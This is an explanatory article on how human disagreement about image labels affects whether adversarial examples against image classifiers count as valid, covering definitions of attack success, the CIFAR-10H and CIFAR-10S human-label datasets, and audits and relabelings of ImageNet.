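# Human disagreement about image labels and the validity of adversarial examples

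## What makes an adversarial example valid, and where human disagreement enters

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "fire truck" or "banana". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of pictures that people have labeled. Research on how classifiers fail often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten everyday classes. ImageNet, in its most common version, has about 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Both datasets record one class, called the gold label, as the correct answer for each image. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images for which its output matches the gold label.

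An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the textbook case, in which a pattern too faint for people to see changes a network's output for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". Attackers find such patterns by systematic search. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) explains that changing any one pixel shifts the network's class probabilities a little. The attacker uses those shifts to adjust the image step by step until the right class becomes improbable or a chosen wrong class becomes probable.

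A perturbation budget keeps the modified image close to the original. It usually limits how far each pixel value may move. For example, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other budgets limit the total change across the image. An unrestricted attack has no such numerical limit, so the attacker may recolor a wall or rework a texture, provided the image keeps its true class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may modify each one.

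People supply the labels behind all of these measurements. They disagree about some images even before an attack, and some attacks change what they see. A count of successful attacks can therefore include cases where the label is more doubtful than the classifier's output. Identifying those cases requires a definition of success, and researchers use several different definitions.

### Two definitions of a successful attack

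Write x for the clean image, x′ for the attacked image, f for the classifier, and c for the true labeling, a function that gives every image exactly one correct class. One definition carries the clean image's label over to the attacked image:

f(x′) ≠ c(x)

The other compares the output with the true label of the attacked image itself:

f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

"Carried-label" and "own-label" are convenient names for the two, but the literature uses others. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call them "corrupted instance" and "error region", respectively. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call them "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of all inputs within the budget.

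If the modification preserves the label, then c(x′) = c(x) and the two formulas are equivalent. If the attack turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the output "cat" is an error only under the own-label test, while the correct output, "dog", is an error only under the carried-label test. Any other output, such as "truck", is an error under both. A task with just two classes has no third output, so the definitions contradict each other on every attacked image whose true class has changed.

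A perfect classifier can therefore fail under the carried-label definition. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with strings of bits in place of images, where the true label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a single bit in one of those positions changes the true label, so an attacker allowed to flip one bit "succeeds" on every string, even against the rule that defines the true label. Under the own-label definition, the same rule makes no errors.

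Robust accuracy, as researchers normally compute it, inherits the problem. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write it as

Pr over x [ f(x + δ) = c(x) for every modification δ within the budget ]

and remark that it measures stability rather than correctness, because c(x) appears on the right where c(x + δ) would be needed for correctness. Their own definition of an adversarial perturbation adds label preservation as a separate condition. That gives the notion of a valid adversarial example: the classifier gets the attacked image wrong, and the label used to judge it is still right. In symbols, f(x′) ≠ c(x) and c(x′) = c(x).

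Both groups of theorists, Diochnos's and Gourdeau's, prefer the own-label definition, but most work in practice doesn't use it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers on defenses, and the standard metric in them uses the label of the starting image. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), still describes the own-label version as much less studied. The reason is that, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for the attacked images are usually unavailable. A panel could label the few thousand images that a particular attack produces, but robust accuracy depends on every image within the budget, and no panel can label all of those.

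Elsayed and colleagues count an attacked image as misclassified if the output differs from the human label of the clean image, and they openly assume that small changes don't alter the true class. They also explain that c(x′), the true class of the altered image, is hard to define even in principle, because an altered photograph probably no longer depicts a real scene, so there is no real object to check the label against. Human judgment is about the only available stand-in for c on such images, and it can depend on who is asked.

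### What a small budget guarantees

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most one percent cannot redraw an object's outline, and people recognize objects largely by shape, so it is reasonable to assume that the label survives. The label can survive even if people notice the change, because someone can see that a photograph of a cat has been altered and still see a cat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which people missed small perturbations but were far better at detecting those of 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10.

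The size of a perturbation is still only a crude guide to whether it changes the correct label. Muthukumar and colleagues apply four modifications to an ImageNet picture of a rose hip, each with the same maximum change per pixel, 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a shift in saturation leave a recognizable rose hip, but the fourth modification produces an image of another class. Any per-pixel limit loose enough to allow the three harmless modifications also allows the fourth, and a classifier that keeps the label "rose hip" under all four will mislabel the fourth image.

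Even for smaller perturbations, the direction of the change affects whether people still see the original class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained on attacked images, which resist small perturbations, to design image changes with an L2 norm of 30. With these changes, about 90 percent of human reports no longer named the original class. Random changes of that size hardly affect people, and changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect. Spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values in these images, a norm of 30 is roughly 0.08 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice 8/255. The result therefore does not contradict the assumption that perturbations within the usual per-pixel budgets preserve the label, but it shows that a perturbation cannot be assumed to preserve the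 label just because it is small.

Without a budget, even that presumption is gone. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match and crops or re-films the picture to get past a copyright filter. The changes are obvious, but viewers don't mind because they can still watch the match they wanted to see. People decide whether the content has been preserved. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest based on this principle. Attackers may submit any image, but an image is invalid if the human judges disagree about it. An attacker wins only if every judge calls the image unambiguously a bird (or unambiguously a bicycle) while the model confidently outputs the other class.

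In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) include human judgment in the definition by replacing c with the distribution of labels that human annotators give an image. An attack succeeds only if the most popular human label stays the same after the modification, the classifier's output differs from that label, and people rate the attacked image as hardly more modified than the original. They also assume that the clean image has exactly one correct class and that the classifier got it right. Otherwise, they note, an attacker could claim success by steering the classifier to another valid label, or by leaving an already misclassified image untouched.

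### Four ways a label can become doubtful

A contest can sensibly exclude images that are hard to label. Benchmarks that use gold labels still contain such images, which are hard to label for different reasons. Suppose fifty people each choose one class for an image before an attack and again after it. Each time, the image's soft label is the share of people who chose each class.

A small photograph shows a hoofed animal in fog. Of the fifty people who label it, 28 choose "deer" and 22 choose "horse", and the dataset records "deer". A faint perturbation changes the classifier's answer from "deer" to "horse" but doesn't change how the fifty people divide. The benchmark counts this as a failure, even though the image was ambiguous before the attack and nearly half the people had labeled the original "horse".

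In the next example, all fifty people label a sharp photograph of a tabby "cat". An attack with a large perturbation budget then blunts the ears and lengthens the muzzle, after which twenty-seven people say "cat" and twenty-three say "dog". Here the attack caused the ambiguity. The majority label is still "cat", so the image meets the label condition in Fazlija and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the most popular class, though it may well fail their test for visible modification. But "cat" now leads by only four people, and a classifier that outputs "dog" agrees with nearly half of the fifty.

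An unrestricted attack can change an image so much that people assign it to a different class. For example, it could round off a lemon and shift its color until forty-eight of the fifty people see an orange. Almost all of them now agree on the new class, so "orange" is the correct output. The carried-label definition keeps the original label, so it counts "orange" as a failure and treats a classifier that wrongly outputs "lemon" as robust.

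The last image, a multi-label one, shows a desk with a computer keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug, all three of them ImageNet classes. The gold label is "computer keyboard", and after a small attack the classifier outputs "coffee mug". Nobody disputes that the mug is there, so the attack has moved the classifier from one correct answer to another. The classifier is unstable here but has not made an error. If fifty people may each name only one object, their answers will split among the three, and the soft label will look as divided as the one for the animal in the fog. Asking them which classes are correct, instead of which one is best, distinguishes the two images. The desk then has an accepted label set with three members, while the fog picture still shows only one animal.

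None of the four is a plain labeling mistake. If a dataset records "crab" for a clear photograph of a lobster, all fifty people say "lobster", and correcting the record leaves the image with one undisputed label. No such correction exists for the animal in the fog. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) defines a label uncertainty score that distinguishes the two cases. An evenly divided image scores about 1, and a mislabeled one scores 2.

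An attack on a doubtful image is itself doubtful only if people also see the classifier's new output class in the image. If the classifier had output "truck" for the animal in the fog, or "crocodile" for the desk, none of the fifty people would have agreed, so those attacks would not be in doubt.

### The case for keeping adversarial and ambiguous images apart

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that adversarial examples should not be confused with ambiguous images. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck, have to be found or constructed, whereas adversarial examples are troubling because an attacker can start from almost any picture. To demonstrate this, they took an unambiguous photograph of bananas and changed each pixel by at most 0.01. They could make ResNet-50,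 a standard ImageNet network, label the result "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile", as they chose. They conjecture that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile, and they invite others to prove them wrong.

Experiments with people mostly support the separation. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often tell which label a machine will give an adversarial image. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that guessing a machine's answer is different from sharing it, and even people's ability to guess looks fragile. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) controlled for the choice of images and response options, and agreement between people and networks fell to near chance.

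The best evidence on the other side comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who found a small effect. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People picked the version that the attack had pushed toward "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance, even with no time limit and with pixel changes as small as 2 steps out of 255. People are therefore somewhat sensitive to such perturbations. But the participants had to pick one version, and the original object remained by far the strongest signal in both.

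If Wichmann and Geirhos are right, ambiguity can inflate the count of failures without explaining why classifiers fail. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 test images are ambiguous before the attack, which succeeds on 90 of them and on 510 of the other 900. Robust accuracy is therefore 40 percent. Dropping the ambiguous images raises it to about 43 percent, but the 510 failures on clear images remain. If an undefended classifier fails on all 1,000 images, dropping the ambiguous ones leaves its robust accuracy at zero.

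The argument is weaker for classifiers trained on attacked images. They resist attack on much of the test set at a given perturbation budget, so an attacker can no longer start from almost any image, and the remaining failures may fall disproportionately on images that people also find doubtful. Zhang and Evans found that the robust accuracy of leading such models on CIFAR-10 varied strongly with how uncertain the human labels were, and they suggest that uncertain images may account for a substantial part of the remaining vulnerability. But this is a correlation, and it could also arise because some images are hard for both people and networks. Blur or an odd camera angle can make an image hard to recognize even when its gold label is correct, and an attack that succeeds on such an image has exposed a real error.

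## Datasets that record how people divide over an image's class

Zhang and Evans compared robust accuracy with human uncertainty from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of the labels that about fifty people gave each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. The meaning of each class's share of the votes depends on what the participants saw and which answers they could give.

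### The construction of CIFAR-10H

The researchers recruited 2,571 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.50 for about fifteen minutes of work. Each person classified 200 of the 10,000 test images, twenty from each class. The ten class names surrounded the image, and participants had to click one as quickly and accurately as possible, with no time limit. They first practiced on three blocks of twenty other images and had to repeat any block on which they scored below 75 percent. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) describes the same experiment more fully.

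The positions of the class names differed from person to person, so hasty clicks on a neighboring name fell on different classes. With a fixed layout, these mistakes would have concentrated on one wrong class and looked like a real resemblance.

After every twenty images, participants saw an obvious one as an attention check. The researchers excluded 14 people who got fewer than 75 percent of these checks right. The other 2,557 supplied 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63. The filter was lenient, since each person had about ten checks and could miss two without being excluded. The least accurate participant chose the gold label 71 percent of the time, but the average was 95 percent.

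Individual images vary widely around that average, and on at least one, nobody chose the gold label. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) show a row of CIFAR-10 images with the gold label "cat", which between 4 and 100 percent of people labeled "cat". Most people chose "dog" for some of these images, "frog" for one and "deer" for another. Across the dataset, people most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

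Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because researchers still develop classifiers on it and its test set is small enough to cover completely. They also wanted its low resolution, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs with non-overlapping classes that a few dozen answers per image would reveal very little. CIFAR-10 also contains more images near the boundary between two classes than datasets whose makers picked each image as a good example of its class. Peterson's team chose these images partly because people would disagree about them, so the rate of disagreement does not apply to sharper or more carefully selected photographs.

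Low resolution also makes images ambiguous, which Battleday and colleagues compare to removing information from the picture. A sharper copy of a photograph would probably show whether a dark speck in the sky is a bird or an airplane. Participants saw the images enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, which makes them easier to recognize but adds no detail.

The limitation matters less for judging classifiers on CIFAR-10 itself, because the network also receives only the 32 by 32 pixels. But it complicates the idea of a correct label, since the animal in front of the camera may have been a deer even if nobody can tell from the picture. In that case the gold label is correct about the animal even though the divided vote fairly describes the image.

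### What a vote share mixes together

A vote share records only each person's final choice, not how sure they were. If 31 of 51 people choose "deer" for an image and 20 choose "horse", they may all have been sure of their answers, or they may all have been unable to tell and guessed.

A vote can also hide annotators' doubt completely. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every annotator is 51 percent sure of one class and 49 percent sure of another, all of them will choose the first. The unanimous vote then makes the image look unambiguous.

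Asking people to label the same image again can reveal doubt within a person. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confusion is Real* with images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. They had 31 people sort pictures of humans into "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "baby", and a third of the pictures reappeared in a later questionnaire. Participants gave the repeated picture a different label 17 percent of the time. Carelessness seems to explain little of this, because participants reported at most two accidental clicks per 100 images. They could report only the slips they noticed, but unnoticed slips would have to be many times more common to account for the 17 percent.

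A vote share can hide many changes in individual answers. For one picture of a boy, the share of participants who labeled it correctly rose 19 points, from 42 percent on first viewing to 61 percent on second viewing. But 71 percent of the individuals had changed their answer, and many of the changes canceled out.

The same classes also show why people may disagree even when none of them is in doubt. No rule fixes the age at which a baby becomes a boy or a girl, so two people can see a toddler equally well and label the picture differently. Collecting more votes will correct accidental clicks but will not resolve this kind of disagreement.

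Accidental clicks are rare, but with 51 votes per image they could account for many of the CIFAR-10H images on which only one or two people dissent. If every image were perfectly clear and people still clicked a wrong name 2 percent of the time, all 51 votes would agree on 0.98^51 of the images, or about 36 percent. Battleday and colleagues put the real figure at around 34 percent, and Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, put it at 35.7 percent. Slips cannot explain all the disagreement, because random clicks would not favor "dog" over "truck" for a picture of a cat, and a 2 percent error rate would put five or more wrong votes on fewer than one image in 200.

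Singh and Pakrashi count people as disagreeing about an image whenever the vote on its class is not unanimous. By this rule, people disagree about 64 percent of the images in CIFAR-10H. On 50.4 percent of the images, people disagree while eight neural networks all choose the same class. Singh and Pakrashi describe these images as having multiple valid classifications, but that is too strong, because a single vote for "frog" among 51 does not make "frog" a valid label for a picture of a ship.

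Their second measure, entropy, is less sensitive to a stray vote. For K classes with vote shares p₁ to p_K, it is

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and it runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for votes spread evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, one dissenting vote in 51 gives an entropy of about 0.04, while an even split between two classes gives 0.30.

The unanimity rule also makes it hard to compare datasets with different numbers of voters. Singh and Pakrashi apply it to FER+, a set of small grayscale photographs of faces, each judged for emotion by up to ten people. If all the faces were clear and people slipped 2 percent of the time, ten voters would all agree on about 82 percent of them. The actual figure is 28 percent, so most of the disagreement about facial expressions must be real.

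CIFAR-10H also gave participants no way to answer "several of these", "none of these" or "I can't tell". Someone who recognized nothing still had to click a name, and someone who saw a car beside a truck had to pick one. The form of the answer can affect how much agreement a dataset records. Schmarje and colleagues prepared two versions of a collection of volunteer-tagged plant photographs from Harvard's Arnold Arboretum, both using the same six tags as classes. In the version that keeps only answers with a single tag per person, 89 percent of the answers match the majority, compared with 67 percent in the version that allows several tags. The two versions differ somewhat in their images, but much of the drop can arise without any disagreement, because a person who gives two correct tags casts at least one vote that differs from the majority tag.

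### How precise a share from 51 votes is

Even if every vote were careful and sincere, 51 people would only be a sample of those who might have answered. If a proportion p of all possible participants would choose a class and n of them vote, the standard error of the observed share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If 60 percent of 51 votes go to one class, the standard error of that share is √(0.24 / 51) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is therefore about 47 to 73 percent.

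About fifty votes can leave the majority class of a single image uncertain. In the earlier example of the animal in the fog, the vote of 28 out of 50 for "deer" is less than one standard error from an even split. If the true division is 60 to 40, a fresh panel of 51 people would favor the less popular class about 7 percent of the time. If people are evenly divided, one class will still lead by at least 31 votes to 20 on a panel of that size about one time in six.

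A rule that calls an image ambiguous if the gold label gets less than, say, 60 percent of the votes will therefore classify images near that threshold almost at random. The label uncertainty score has the same problem. When the votes fall on two classes, its standard error is twice that of the gold label's share, because each vote that switches sides lowers one share and raises the other. A 60 to 40 split in favor of the gold label gives a score of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.14. Even a unanimous vote is compatible with up to about 6 percent of people dissenting.

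These errors largely cancel in averages over thousands of images, so CIFAR-10H supports claims about the whole dataset much better than claims about a single image. A bias remains when researchers select the images that divided people most, because some of them will have done so only by chance. A second panel would, on average, agree more about the selected images than the first did.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Bringing it down to 2 percentage points for a 60 percent share takes 600 votes per image, or six million for the whole test set. The formula also assumes that the voters are a random sample of the people whose judgment matters, so it does not account for how a different population would have answered.

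### Asking each person for probabilities

Collins and colleagues tried to get more information from each person instead. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, most of them chosen because the CIFAR-10H votes on them were especially divided. They recruited 248 people in the United States. Each person saw 25 different images and two repeats, and about six people judged each image.

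For each image, participants named the most probable class and gave it a probability between 0 and 100 percent. They could add a second class and its probability, and they ticked every class that the image definitely did not belong to. If someone gives "truck" 70 percent and "automobile" 20 percent, the remaining 10 percent is divided equally among the classes not ruled out. The image's soft label is the average of these distributions. If everyone is 51 percent sure of one class and 49 percent sure of another, CIFAR-10S records a near-even split, whereas CIFAR-10H would record unanimity.

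Classifiers trained on these labels, which came from six people per image, performed about as well as classifiers trained on CIFAR-10H's 51 votes per image. The two sets of labels were similar but not interchangeable, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their entropies. The choice of images may have lowered the correlation somewhat, because correlations tend to be lower when nearly all the images are hard.

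Asking detailed questions about each image requires fewer annotators than collecting single-click labels, but more annotation time in total. Participants took a median of 32 seconds to answer all the questions about an image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click in CIFAR-10H. Six detailed answers therefore take about 192 seconds per image, while 51 clicks take about 92. The method is most useful where suitable annotators are hard to find, as in medicine.

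Six people are enough for training but may be too few to decide whether a particular image is ambiguous. Training uses many images, so errors in individual labels can cancel out. If each of the six people chose a single class, a 60 percent share would have a standard error of 20 percentage points. Asking them for probabilities instead reduces this error if all six have similar doubts, but helps much less if each person is certain and they disagree.

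The instructions asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so a stated probability of 70 percent may combine a participant's own doubt with a guess about other people. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that "50 percent" may not mean the same thing to everyone.

The answers were fairly stable, however. When people saw an image again, only about 7 percent changed their most probable class, and the others changed its probability by an average of 6 percent. This is well below the 17 percent in the study by Fröhlich and colleagues, but those participants had to apply classes with vague age limits, and many spread the questionnaires over several days.

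### Experts and sharper images

CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S cannot show whether disagreement would disappear if trained people looked at sharper pictures. The benchmark by Schmarje and colleagues is more informative because it combines ten image datasets with repeated labels, some from specialists. Four of the datasets show the range of agreement, which is the share of answers that match the majority answer for the image.

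| Task | Image size in pixels | Classes | Who judged | Answers per image | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10H) | 32 × 32 | 10 | Crowd workers | 51 | 95% |
| Plankton | 96 × 96 | 10 | Citizen scientists | 24 | 93% |
| Quality of MRI scans | 224 × 224 | 2 | Radiologists | 100 | 72% |
| Injuries to pigs' tails | 96 × 96 | 4 | Hired workers with domain knowledge | 7 | 65% |

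The radiologists agreed far less than the crowd workers, although they had larger images and only two classes to choose from. With 100 answers, random guessing between two classes would produce about 54 percent agreement, so 72 percent is far from consensus. The figure for the pigs' tails is probably too high, because in a panel of seven each person's own vote strongly influences the majority.

A likely reason for the difference in agreement is the kind of question each group was asked. Scan quality and injury severity are matters of degree, so experts who can see an image clearly may still disagree about where "good" ends or "severe" begins. The citizen scientists had to tell kinds of plankton apart, which is closer to naming an object, and they agreed almost as often as the people who labeled CIFAR-10.

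The datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expertise or resolution. The radiologists were rating the quality of scans, so their 72 percent does not estimate how often doctors disagree about a disease. Still, the comparison shows that tiny pictures and careless crowd workers do not explain all human disagreement about images. Peterson and colleagues expected few errors on sharp photographs of everyday objects as long as the classes do not overlap, but they note that large modern datasets no longer guarantee this.

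### Votes on modified images

Almost all of these votes concern unmodified images, so they measure ambiguity before the attack. Applying them to an attacked image means assuming that the attack would not change how people vote.

ImageNet-16H is a partial exception. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected it for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, a study of how to combine human and machine judgments. They took 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes and distorted each at four strengths with phase noise, which scrambles how the coarse and fine patterns in a picture line up. Together, 145 people made 28,997 classifications of the resulting 4,800 images, at least six per image, and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. People became less accurate as the noise increased, and their accuracy varied with their stated confidence.

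These votes show how human judgments change as an image gets worse. But phase noise is random, whereas an attacker looks for a change that will push a classifier toward a wrong class. Even the weakest of the four distortions is considerable, and the participants did not label the undistorted photographs, so there are no votes on the originals for comparison. Six votes per image are also too few to track how judgments of a single picture change from one noise level to the next.

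In a direct test, one panel would label the original image and another would label the attacked version. With 51 people in each panel and shares near 60 percent, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 10 points, so on a single image only a shift of roughly 19 points or more could be distinguished from sampling noise. The tabby's "cat" votes, which fell from 50 to 27 out of 50, shifted by far more than that. An attack that moved one voter in ten from "deer" to "horse" would usually go undetected on a single image, and researchers would have to average over many attacked images to detect it.

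## What relabeling ImageNet found about multi-object and ambiguous images

ImageNet's photographs are sharper than CIFAR-10's, but many clearly show objects from several classes, and some classes overlap or mean the same thing. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have rechecked the labels by asking people which classes are correct for each image. Their results indicate how often an attack could change a classifier's prediction from one correct class to another.

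### How a search term became the correct answer

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet was originally labeled. Its makers took their classes from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words grouped by meaning. They collected pictures for each class from the web and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, along with the class's definition and a Wikipedia link. The workers only had to confirm that the object was there, and they were not offered other classes. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), workers were instructed to accept a picture regardless of clutter or the number of objects in it, because the makers wanted variety.

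The gold label is therefore usually the search term used to find the picture. A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mug on it could come up in a search for either "desk" or "coffee mug". If it came up in the search for "desk", the workers would correctly confirm that it shows a desk, and its label would usually be "desk".

Some identical photographs have different labels in ImageNet. Researchers usually test on the validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 per class, because the labels of the official test set are not public. Kisel and colleagues found that 797 of these images also occur, pixel for pixel, in the training set, always under another class. A network that had memorized its training images perfectly would get all 797 wrong. Leaving them out raised the accuracy of one standard network, EfficientNetV2, by about one percentage point.

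Asking about one class at a time also let wrong labels through. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a school bus with the gold label "passenger car" and a feather boa with the gold label "quill". Either label can seem acceptable to someone who sees no alternative. A worker who had seen "school bus" next to "passenger car" would probably have chosen "school bus".

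### Where a single label fails

The most common difficulty is a picture with several objects. Kisel and colleagues reproduce a photograph from the class "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least eleven other classes, including a keyboard, a printer, an iPod and a desk. The gold label does not always name the most prominent object. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) show a wedding picture with the gold label "picket fence". The fence is in the background, while a groom, a gown, a suit and a bow tie, all ImageNet classes, fill the foreground.

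Some ImageNet classes differ only in name. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, on the training images labeled "laptop". It assigned 45 percent of them to "notebook" and 36 percent to "laptop". An attack that changes a classifier's answer from one of these names to the other counts as a success on the benchmark, even though nobody looking at the picture could say what the classifier got wrong.

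Other classes overlap. WordNet's "tusker" is any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant with tusks belongs to both classes. Classes for parts of objects cause a similar problem, because almost every photograph of a sports car also shows a car wheel.

Animal species are also difficult because a picture may show a single animal with a single correct name that most people don't know. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to check four classes from the weasel family in the validation set. The gold label was right for 68 percent of the "mink" pictures, 44 percent of the "weasel" pictures and 32 percent of the "polecat" pictures. Only one of the 50 "black-footed ferrets" was a black-footed ferret, and most of the others were domestic ferrets. Expert knowledge resolves many such cases, but the expert still called 30 percent of the "mink" pictures ambiguous because they were blurred, the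 animal was too far away or something hid its distinctive features.

Some photographs fit no ImageNet class. For example, all 50 validation images labeled "canoe" show kayaks, which have no class of their own. Someone correcting the labels can either count all 50 as wrong or rename the class "kayak" and count them all as right. The dataset's error rate therefore depends partly on whether a class is defined by its name or by its images.

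Finally, some pictures don't show the detail that would decide between two classes. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a shore with the gold label "lakeshore" that could equally be a seashore, because the far side of the water is out of view. Like the picture of the animal in the fog, this one is ambiguous before any attack.

### ReaL: any correct answer counts

Beyer and colleagues covered the whole validation set. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they used networks to propose candidate labels. From 19 networks, they chose six whose proposals included 97 percent of the labels that five computer vision experts had given to a trial set of 256 images. They kept the gold label without review if all the networks agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check.

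Five crowd workers saw each of these images with up to eight candidate classes at a time. For each candidate, they answered "yes" if they were 95 percent sure it was present, "no" if they were 95 percent sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical method estimated how often each worker erred and weighted the answers accordingly. For animals, the researchers added the gold label as a sixth vote, because these labels often came from specialist websites. This process produced 57,553 accepted labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no accepted label.

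With Lᵢ as the accepted label set of image xᵢ, and N as the number of images that have at least one accepted label, the new score is

ReaL accuracy = (1 / N) × Σ [ f(xᵢ) ∈ Lᵢ ]

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier's output is in the set and 0 otherwise. "ReaL" stands for "reassessed labels". ResNet-50 scores 76.1 percent on the gold labels and 82.9 percent on ReaL, so more than a quarter of its apparent errors on unmodified photographs disappear. Some of that gain may come from dropping the 3,163 images on which the workers could not settle on any label.

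The gold labels score only 90.0 percent against the new labels, and by 2020 the best networks scored slightly higher. Networks had also learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to record. More than three quarters of the images labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. An observer who recognized everything and picked one correct class at random would match the gold label on about 30 percent of these images, but two leading networks matched it on 71 percent. They must have used cues largely unrelated to which objects are present, perhaps the framing of the picture. An attacker may be able to change the output from one correct class to another by disturbing only such a cue.

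### Trained reviewers and the limits of human accuracy

Shankar and colleagues used fewer people with far more practice. Three members of the team spent three months marking 182,597 distinct predictions from 72 networks as correct or incorrect. The predictions covered 20,000 ImageNet validation images and 20,683 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way. On ImageNet, 18.2 percent of the images had more than one correct label, and those images had an average of 2.3 correct labels.

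After long training, five people then classified 2,000 images, half from each dataset, and could choose any of the 1,000 classes. When any correct label counted, they scored between 92 and 97 percent on the ImageNet half, and between 97 and 99 percent on the inanimate objects in that half. Ten of the 2,000 images were misclassified by all five participants, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

People who know the classes therefore make few errors on ImageNet's objects when any object in the picture counts as a correct answer. Much of the apparent disagreement about objects must come from having to name just one. The same five people also decided which answers were correct, which could have inflated their scores. To limit this, the researchers hid each participant's own answers during the review and mixed in predictions from networks.

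### An audit that counted multi-label images as errors

To find wrong labels without checking every image, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, which flags an image if a network gives another class an unusually high probability. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the network gives to that class on images labeled with it, so classes on which the network is consistently less confident get a lower threshold. The method flagged 5,440 images in the ImageNet validation set.

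For each flagged image, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the gold label, the network's predicted label, both, or neither. An image counted as a label error unless at least three workers chose the gold label alone. By this rule, 2,916 images, or 5.8 percent of the validation set, had label errors. The same audit confirmed errors in only 0.54 percent of CIFAR-10's test images.

The rule treats an incomplete label as a wrong one. For 597 of the 2,916 images, most workers had answered "both", so the gold label was correct. The researchers' higher estimate of nearly 20 percent has the same problem. It is based on experts who reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. The experts found errors in 16 percent of the unflagged images, but more than half of those errors were images that showed both classes. When flagged and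 unflagged images are weighted by their share of the validation set, about 9 percent of images have a missing or wrong gold label, and another 9 or 10 percent have a correct but incomplete one.

The experts also disagreed with each other. At least two judged each image, and at first they agreed on only 77 percent of the images, even though they had just four answers to choose from and could look up unfamiliar classes. They settled the rest by discussion, and the published labels record the resulting consensus.

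### ReImageNet

The most thorough revision so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues presented in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026). Seven annotators, trained in-house, went through all 50,000 validation images in groups of related classes. Before labeling a group, they studied its pictures and wrote down what each class actually contains. The team preferred renaming a class to discarding its pictures. The annotators then drew a box around each object that belongs to an ImageNet class and stands out at first sight. Networks suggested objects and classes, which the annotators could accept or ignore.

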